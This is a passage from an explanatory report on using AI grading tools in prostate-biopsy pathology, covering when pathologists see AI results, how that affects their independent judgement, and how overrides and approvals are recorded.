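The study excluded 47 of 1,660 cases, 14 of them (0.8% of the total) because the AI or the link to it wasn't working or slides hadn't uploaded. Technical failures were probably more common than this, since the team didn't record them systematically and resolved some by rescanning. On slides it did process, the AI counted cribriform glands as pattern 4 without distinguishing them from other pattern 4 glands, and marked intraductal carcinoma (cancer growing inside existing ducts) as suspicious without identifying it.

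The slide viewer needs to show whether the AI found nothing suspicious on a slide or hasn't analysed it. If both kinds of slide appear without marks, a pathologist used to searching unmarked slides quickly may do the same with one the AI hasn't analysed.

### Before, during or after the pathologist's own read

| When the AI result appears | Effect on time | Effect on independent judgement |
|---|---|---|
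| Before she reads the slide | Can save the most, for example by setting benign slides aside | She never judges the slides set aside, and reads the others already knowing the AI's answer |
| During the read, on request | Can save searching and stains | She may look before making up her mind |
| After she locks a diagnosis | Adds time to view the result and resolve disagreements | She has a first judgement, but knows that a check will follow |

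Both Gu papers cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues with veterinary radiologists, whose findings on X-rays agreed more with the AI's when they saw its suggestions from the start. This suggests that the timing of AI suggestions affects judgement, but closer agreement doesn't mean greater accuracy.

Locking in a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result is the slowest option. The third English hospital also tried it, but stopped after 11 cases because the detailed data entry and compulsory reviews took too long. Some of that work served the research, so a routine version would be quicker. The locked phase also couldn't reduce stain requests, because pathologists had already ordered the stains they wanted. The AI's result can help a pathologist avoid a stain only if she sees it before deciding whether to order one, when she is in doubt and most open to influence.

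Even a diagnosis locked before the AI checks the slide can be influenced by the AI. In one case, a pathologist noticed a tiny suspicious focus, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering a stain. Knowing that the AI would check the slide, the pathologist locked the case as benign. The AI flagged the focus, and a stain led to a diagnosis of grade group 1 cancer. Browning and colleagues count this as a change due to AI, but they say the pathologist would have ordered the stain if there had been no AI.

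The prospect of a check may also make pathologists more cautious. At one hospital, they diagnosed atypical small acinar proliferation in 9.2% of cases in the locked phase, compared with 6.0% without AI and 3.9% when they could see its output from the start. The team suggests that pathologists may have overthought cases to avoid being proved wrong by the AI, though the difference may be due to chance.

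As a compromise, the pathologist could record a provisional diagnosis, and whether she would order a stain, before she opens the AI's result. She could then decide about the stain with the AI's help. This would preserve her first judgement and could keep much of the saving in stains, but it wouldn't save any search time.

### Recording an override

In one English case, the pathologist chose grade group 3, the AI suggested 4, and a second pathologist chose 5, which became the final grade. The AI's disagreement led to the review that raised the grade, but a record with only the AI's 4 and the final 5 would make it look as if a pathologist had rejected the AI's suggestion. A useful record therefore needs the first diagnosis, the AI's output and software version, the final diagnosis, and what settled the disagreement. When pathologists see the AI's output from the start, there is no first diagnosis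 to record.

The English rule that exempted disagreements over grade group 4 or 5 from review applied to 18 cases. Pathologists could also disregard a mark on one core if another core clearly contained cancer. These rules save work where the answer is unlikely to affect treatment. But to find out whether its tool over-calls pattern 5, a laboratory also needs to record the exempted grade group disagreements.

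xPath's buttons record a decision on each mark, which gives much more detail. The cost adds up, though. A lymph-node specimen with nine slides and seven marks per slide would need 63 clicks, or about a minute at one second each. A laboratory could reduce this by asking only about marks that would change the report.

Developers can use these records to improve a tool, which Lindvall sees as an advantage of having pathologists review every AI finding. But an approval is weak evidence that a mark is right, because experts in Marzahl and colleagues' experiment left most of the planted false labels in place. A tool trained on such approvals would learn to repeat its own mistakes. It would be safer to train it on cases settled by a stain or by a pathologist who hadn't seen the AI's output.
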